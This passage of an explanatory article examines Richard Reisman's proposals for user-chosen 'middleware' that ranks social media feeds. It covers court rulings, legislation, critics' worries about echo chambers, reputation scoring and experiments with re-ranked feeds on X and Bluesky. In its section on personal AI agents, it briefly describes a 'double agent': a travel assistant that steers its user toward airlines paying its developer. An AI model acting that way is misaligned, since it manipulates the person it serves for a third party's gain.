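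Texas and Florida took the opposite approach in 2021 with laws restricting how platforms moderate posts. Both governors presented the laws as a defence against censorship by technology companies, according to Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained*. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another held that platforms have no First Amendment right to moderate. Fukuyama filed a Supreme Court brief against both laws. Reisman welcomed the brief in *The Supreme Court Can Help Fix Social Media Governance With NetChoice Ruling* because it pointed to a different way to manage moderation that would better address the states' concerns.

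In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the justices unanimously set aside both appeals rulings and sent the cases back, according to Just Security's *The Supreme Court Protects Social Media Platforms’ Ability to Filter* (2024). Fitzhenry (2024) reports in *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media* that a majority also expressed the view that a feed such as Facebook's is a "distinctive expressive product". The First Amendment therefore protects much of the ranking that Reisman considers illegitimate.

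*Moody* makes Reisman's strongest remedy, a law stripping Facebook of its ranking, harder to defend because the Court treats that ranking as the company's own expression. Keller's lighter version, in which Facebook keeps its feed and others can offer alternatives, has a better chance. The majority accepted that the government may protect the public's access to many sources, for example through competition law. It also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and not to the platform's own content standards.

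Legal scholars have developed arguments close to Reisman's. In *Listeners’ Choices Online* (2025), James Grimmelmann distinguishes the functions of a media company, including delivering speech, hosting it and selecting it for an audience, and asks what role listeners' choices should play in each. *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online* (2025), a comment on his article, explains that he sees free speech as a matching problem, in which the aim is to connect speakers with people who want to hear them and spare those who do not. Unlike Reisman's point about refusal, this view covers the listeners who are frustrated when a platform blocks a post they wanted.

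Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a browser extension that would let people empty their Facebook feeds by automatically unfollowing everyone. In *Zuckerman v. Meta*, filed in May 2024, he asked a federal court to declare that Section 230 protected him, relying on an operative provision that shields people who supply the technical means to restrict access to material. The judge dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, and did not decide whether the provision protected him.

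Legislators have done more about moving data than about ranking. The ACCESS Act, first introduced in the US Senate in 2019, came closest to Reisman's plan. It would have required large platforms to let users authorise a third party to manage their content and settings, which its sponsors called "delegatability". In January 2024 Reisman described the bill as pending, but it expired with that Congress.

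He also cites the European Union's Digital Markets Act, whose main obligations have applied since March 2024. It requires the largest platforms to give users, and third parties the users authorise, continuous access to the users' data. Its requirement to connect with rival services covers messaging but not social feeds. In 2021 Keller mentioned proposals that a companion law, the Digital Services Act, require outside ranking services. The final version requires only that very large platforms offer one ranking option that does not rely on profiling the user.

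Utah's Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 and set to take effect in July 2026, requires social media companies to let users transfer their data and share it between services. This would make it easier to leave a platform or to use two at once. But the act does not give users who stay on Facebook the right to have someone else rank their feed.

### Personal AI agents

Reisman has extended delegation to personal AI agents, software that deals with other systems on a user's behalf. He and the technology-policy writer Richard Whitt distinguish how capable an agent is from how faithfully it serves its user. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the KnowMeBots*, calls these qualities "agenticity" and "agentiality", and warns that a capable agent with no duty of loyalty can be a "double agent". For example, a travel assistant might book flights well but steer its user towards airlines that pay its developer.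 In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (2024), Reisman and Whitt call for many agents, each faithful to its own user, that negotiate with one another. They reject the idea that a developer could align one system to serve everybody's interests. Reisman's July 2025 essay adds that regulation should make AI systems put their users first even when that conflicts with corporate interests. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) also proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that build or deploy consumer agents, and notes that nothing currently requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Even a loyal agent needs access to the services its user wants to deal with, and Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, complains that platforms block such agents arbitrarily.

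## Whether user choice would divide the public, and his reply

If people can choose their own filters, some will choose ones that show them falsehood or hatred. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, who studied media and politics at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, replied to Fukuyama in *Quarantining Misinformation* (2021), supporting more user control but arguing that he had defined the problem too narrowly. They developed this point in a second discussion at the October 2021 event where Reisman debated Fukuyama. Hendrix published both discussions.

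Faris did not think the autumn of 2020 would have gone better if some middleware had freely passed on posts calling the presidential election stolen. He expected filtering services to copy the divisions in the American media, with Fox News, Breitbart or Infowars having the most influence on conservative audiences. He thought middleware "would just exacerbate the echo chambers, if anything", but he liked the idea that people would know who had picked their posts.

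Donovan was more worried about manipulation. A decade earlier, about a thousand people acting together could make a topic trend on a platform, and an industry selling fake followers and similar services had since developed. She feared that middleware would make such businesses respectable. She also noted that figures such as the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones lost about half their audience almost at once when the big platforms banned them. On the common network Reisman hopes for, that audience could choose a filter that still showed Jones. But Donovan also wanted many competing platforms instead of a few huge ones, because a manipulator would have to spend far more to reach everybody, and that argument supports Reisman's case.

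At the Stanford conference a month later, Kate Starbird objected that labels can backfire and do nothing about how posts spread. Reisman reports that she also doubted that a variety of filters would break up echo chambers, and thought it might make them worse. Katrina Ligett pointed out that a platform, unlike a billboard, learns from everyone's reactions who is most susceptible to a message and when. She therefore wanted remedies that addressed people's data collectively as well as what each person receives.

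Fukuyama called toxic content the central threat to American democracy, but he did not think policy could aim to eliminate lawful speech, and he considered it illegitimate for private companies to suppress it. He conceded that middleware might deepen polarisation for some people. This concession barely weakens his own case, but it could undermine Reisman's hope that middleware would improve discussion.

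### Smaller bubbles

In his April 2021 essay, Reisman replies that people have always joined cults, but that cults' ideas now spread faster and more widely. He compares a platform to an open tray of water, which sloshes in large waves. An ice-cube divider breaks up the waves, and he expects separate filters to do the same to viral posts.

A hypothetical example shows when this would work. Suppose one filter serves everyone, and each person who shares a false post leads 1.5 others, on average, to share it. If 1,000 people share the post at first, another 1,500 share it in the first round after that, 2,250 in the second, and more than 57,000 in the tenth.

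Suppose only a fifth of users have that filter. The rest have one that ranks the post lower, so that a sharer whose followers all used it would produce 0.5 new sharers. If everyone's followers are a random mix of the two groups, each sharer produces (0.2 × 1.5) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7 new sharers on average. The first thousand sharers produce 700 more, who produce 490, and the post eventually stops spreading.

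But people who choose the same filter may well follow one another. If 90% of the followers of each person in that fifth are also in it, each sharer in the group produces 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 new sharers inside it and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 outside it. The post keeps spreading within the group and hardly reaches anyone else.

Reisman could call that a success, because the post no longer spreads across the whole network. Faris would see a large minority passing around a falsehood that other people rarely come across and so rarely rebut. Some bubbles would be large. Fukuyama estimated that perhaps a third of American voters believed there had been massive fraud in the 2020 election.

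The example also shows that variety alone does not reduce sharing. If half the users had a filter that yielded 2.0 new sharers and half had one that yielded 1.0, a random mix would still average 1.5. Randomly chosen filters would therefore help only if they promoted different posts, so that only a minority of filters promoted any given post.

### Circuit breakers

No single user's filter can slow a post across the whole network, so Reisman also wants "circuit breakers", an idea he takes from stock exchanges, which pause trading if prices move too fast for people to think. Filtering services would report problem posts to the platforms or to an internet-wide coordinating service. Once reports about a fast-spreading post passed a threshold, the platforms would delay sharing it and make it harder to pass on. The specialised agency he proposes would oversee the system, much as the Securities and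 Exchange Commission oversees the financial markets.

In the example, a circuit breaker would have to bring 1.35 below 1. A delay that only made people share the post later would slow its growth without stopping it. The growth would stop if the delay made a little over a quarter of those people lose interest.

The circuit breaker brings back some of the central control that Reisman wants to remove. A stock exchange can measure a fall in prices, but somebody has to decide which posts count as a problem. If the breaker tripped whenever a post spread quickly, it would also delay an earthquake warning. If it tripped when users reported a post, Donovan's thousand organised people could delay a true story by reporting it.

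Reisman suggests that users might be free to opt out of some or all of these controls. That would respect their freedom of impression, but the people most eager to see the false post would be the most likely to opt out. He also suggests that regulators might penalise services that negligently fail to slow borderline material, which would give cautious services a reason to slow too much material.

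### Agency, social mediation and reputation

Reisman (2024), in *Three Pillars of Human Discourse*, gives a fuller reply. He thinks the debate about middleware has concentrated on the power to choose and neglected the things that help people choose well. He names three "pillars":

- Agency is the freedom and ability to choose what to hear, think and say, and which groups to join.
- Social mediation, in this scheme, is the work of people and institutions in networks that the listener has chosen.
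- Reputation is knowledge of how far to trust a source, which may apply only to one subject or community.

Suppose a woman's running club is discussing a rumour about a vaccine. A nurse in the club provides mediation by explaining what the rumour leaves out before passing it on. The nurse has a good reputation because the members know from experience that the nurse is usually right. The woman has agency because she can stop listening to the club if its advice turns out to be bad.

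Reisman lists the weaknesses of each pillar and explains how the other two should correct them.

| Pillar | Weaknesses | Corrections from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Polarisation, echo chambers, poor choices | Mediation supplies better options and more context. Reputation draws people to trusted sources and gives speakers a reason to protect their good name. |
| Social mediation | Paternalism, tyranny of the majority, narrow-mindedness | Agency limits the power of any one group. Reputation discourages people from listening to overbearing mediators. |
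| Reputation | Gaming, unreliable raters, loss of privacy | Agency lets people switch to a more reliable system. Mediation makes it harder for false reputations to spread. |

None of these corrections deals with privacy, which he leaves to the data infomediaries he proposed in 2023.

The scheme is an imperfect answer to Faris because people choose their mediators too. Members of the fifth in the earlier example would turn to one another for context and trust one another's judgment. Mediation and reputation would then reinforce their choice of filter, unless they also belonged to groups with other views, as the woman might in her running club. Reisman admits that middleware cannot bridge divides by itself and that people and communities have to do it, using tools that middleware makes possible.

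One such tool would look for "surprising validators", an idea he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to dismiss a correction from an opponent but may stop and think if it comes from someone their own group trusts. The tool could move such people's posts up the feed.

### Rating the raters

Reisman's method for judging quality is to "rate the raters and weight the ratings". Suppose 100 strangers, each with a weight of 0.01, like one article, and three respected doctors, each with a weight of 0.5, like another. The second article scores higher, 1.5 to 1.0. He wants the weights to come from users because he rejects both raw popularity, which he calls "mob rule", and panels of appointed experts.

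Reisman would score people much as PageRank, the formula on which Google built its search engine, scores web pages. PageRank treats a link to a page as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score. Because each score depends on other scores, a computer calculates them in rounds. Every page starts with the same score and divides most of it among the pages it links to, while the rest goes equally to all pages. The computer repeats this until the scores settle. In Reisman's version, people's likes, shares and comments would be the votes.

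People will try to cheat. They could have fake accounts endorse one another, just as website owners built "link farms", groups of sites that linked to one another to climb Google's rankings. Reisman would give less weight to accounts with unverified owners or short histories. That would make cheating harder, but it would also reduce the influence of honest people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

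Majority rule is hard to avoid when reputation determines what people see. Suppose 80% of users endorse only one another, and the other 20% do the same. PageRank run over the whole network would give the larger group 80% of the reputation, and its favourites would lead everyone's feed. Reisman would let users decide whose judgments count, so the calculation can start from the people each user trusts. This also helps against fake accounts, which gain no reputation unless one of those people, or someone they trust, endorses them. But a calculation that starts inside the 20% never reaches anyone outside it, which creates an echo chamber. Only people whom both groups trust can make either outcome less extreme.

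Both calculations require data on who reacted to what across the whole network, so fully separate filters would not work. The services would have to share the data that Ligett called collective. They could still weight it differently, but fake endorsements in the shared data would distort all their results, and whoever ran the pool could influence every feed. Reisman's plan therefore has a more centralised base than his talk of many small filters suggests.

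### Experiments with re-ranked feeds

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested outside ranking in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

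Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for one group, and for another it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each group had its own control group.

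Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their controls, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team had not removed any posts, partly because of concerns about censorship.

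The experiment shows that outside software can re-rank a feed and slightly change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show which ranking people would choose, since the researchers assigned the feeds and 74% of participants noticed no effect. The results from the group that saw more hostile posts also weaken Reisman's case, because a partisan filter could easily add about 11 such posts a day, as the extension did.

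Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they gave 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

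Two of the five rankings had a significant effect on their own. One ranked constructive posts higher and insulting ones lower, which reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added news from 95 credible outlets and reduced it by 0.044, but participants also reported worse experiences on the platforms. In a market for filters, people might drop a service that makes them less hostile if they enjoy it less. The first ranking is more promising because it did not significantly worsen the experiences participants reported.

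A third ranking was close to Reisman's idea of surprising validators. It showed participants posts in which liberals took conservative positions and conservatives took liberal ones. It had no significant effect on hostility by itself, and participants liked their feeds less. It did not quite test his idea, because a language model picked the posts and participants did not necessarily trust the speakers.

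Stray and colleagues also review experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds had no measurable effect on polarisation, which weakens the case for circuit breakers. Showing people less from like-minded sources also had no measurable effect, which suggests that critics may overestimate the influence of echo chambers. But the dispute over virality depends on what would happen if a whole community adopted the same filter, and these experiments don't show that because they changed only the feeds of scattered individuals.

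A few studies come closer to testing user choice. In an earlier experiment by R. Levy, which Stray and colleagues cite, participants had to subscribe themselves to news outlets from the other political side, and polarisation fell by a similar 0.03 standard deviations. So some people will accept an unfamiliar source if somebody offers it.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people according to their own stated values. The results suggest that ranking by what people say they want could produce better feeds than ranking by engagement alone. This is encouraging for Reisman, although it is easier to follow one's values when choosing for an imaginary reader than for oneself.

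Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had people specify custom feeds for Bluesky, the network that grew out of Dorsey's project. Participants preferred the feeds produced from a guided interview to those they had described without help. People may therefore need help even to get the feeds they want. Neither study tested whether the resulting feeds made people less hostile.

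### What Bluesky users choose

Bluesky has let anyone publish a custom feed since 2023, and users can add as many as they want. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 of these feeds in January 2026, when Bluesky had 31.8 million active accounts by their count. Bluesky does not disclose who uses a feed, so they used likes as a substitute. Of these feeds, 49,069 had any likes, typically about three, and 121 had more than 1,000.

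The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total, so even if every like came from a different person, only about 4% of active accounts would have liked a feed. The true share must be lower, because some people like several. According to *Bluesky* (2024), 139,033 users had given feeds 295,902 likes by then. But people can use a feed without liking it.

Most of the feeds collect posts that contain certain words or hashtags, often for a hobby or a profession. They rarely try to judge quality in the way Reisman has in mind. The creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed also had little data on how people used their feeds and received little feedback, so competition gives them few clues about what to improve.

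Bluesky's For You feed is much closer to his plan. *Serving the For You Feed*, by Spacecowboy, describes how the software finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. In spring 2026, about 72,000 people loaded the feed each day, while about a million Bluesky accounts liked something daily. It runs on a gaming computer in its creator's living room and costs about $30 a month. A hobbyist can run it because Bluesky makes everyone's likes public, so the feed depends on the kind of pooled data that Ligett described. People choose this personalised feed, but it ranks posts by shared taste and is not designed to bridge divisions.

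Bluesky does not yet show whether choice divides the public, as Faris fears, or improves discussion, as Reisman hopes, because so few people there choose feeds. Either outcome would require large numbers of people to switch.

Bluesky also lets outsiders run moderation services, which label posts and accounts. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), the company's own service applies to every account by default, while users have to subscribe to outside services, which limits their reach. Users can also share blocklists. In *Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026), Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues mapped blocking by individuals and through lists across 34 million users. Bluesky adds another moderation service by default for people who connect from Germany, India, Turkey, Russia or Brazil, to comply with national requirements.
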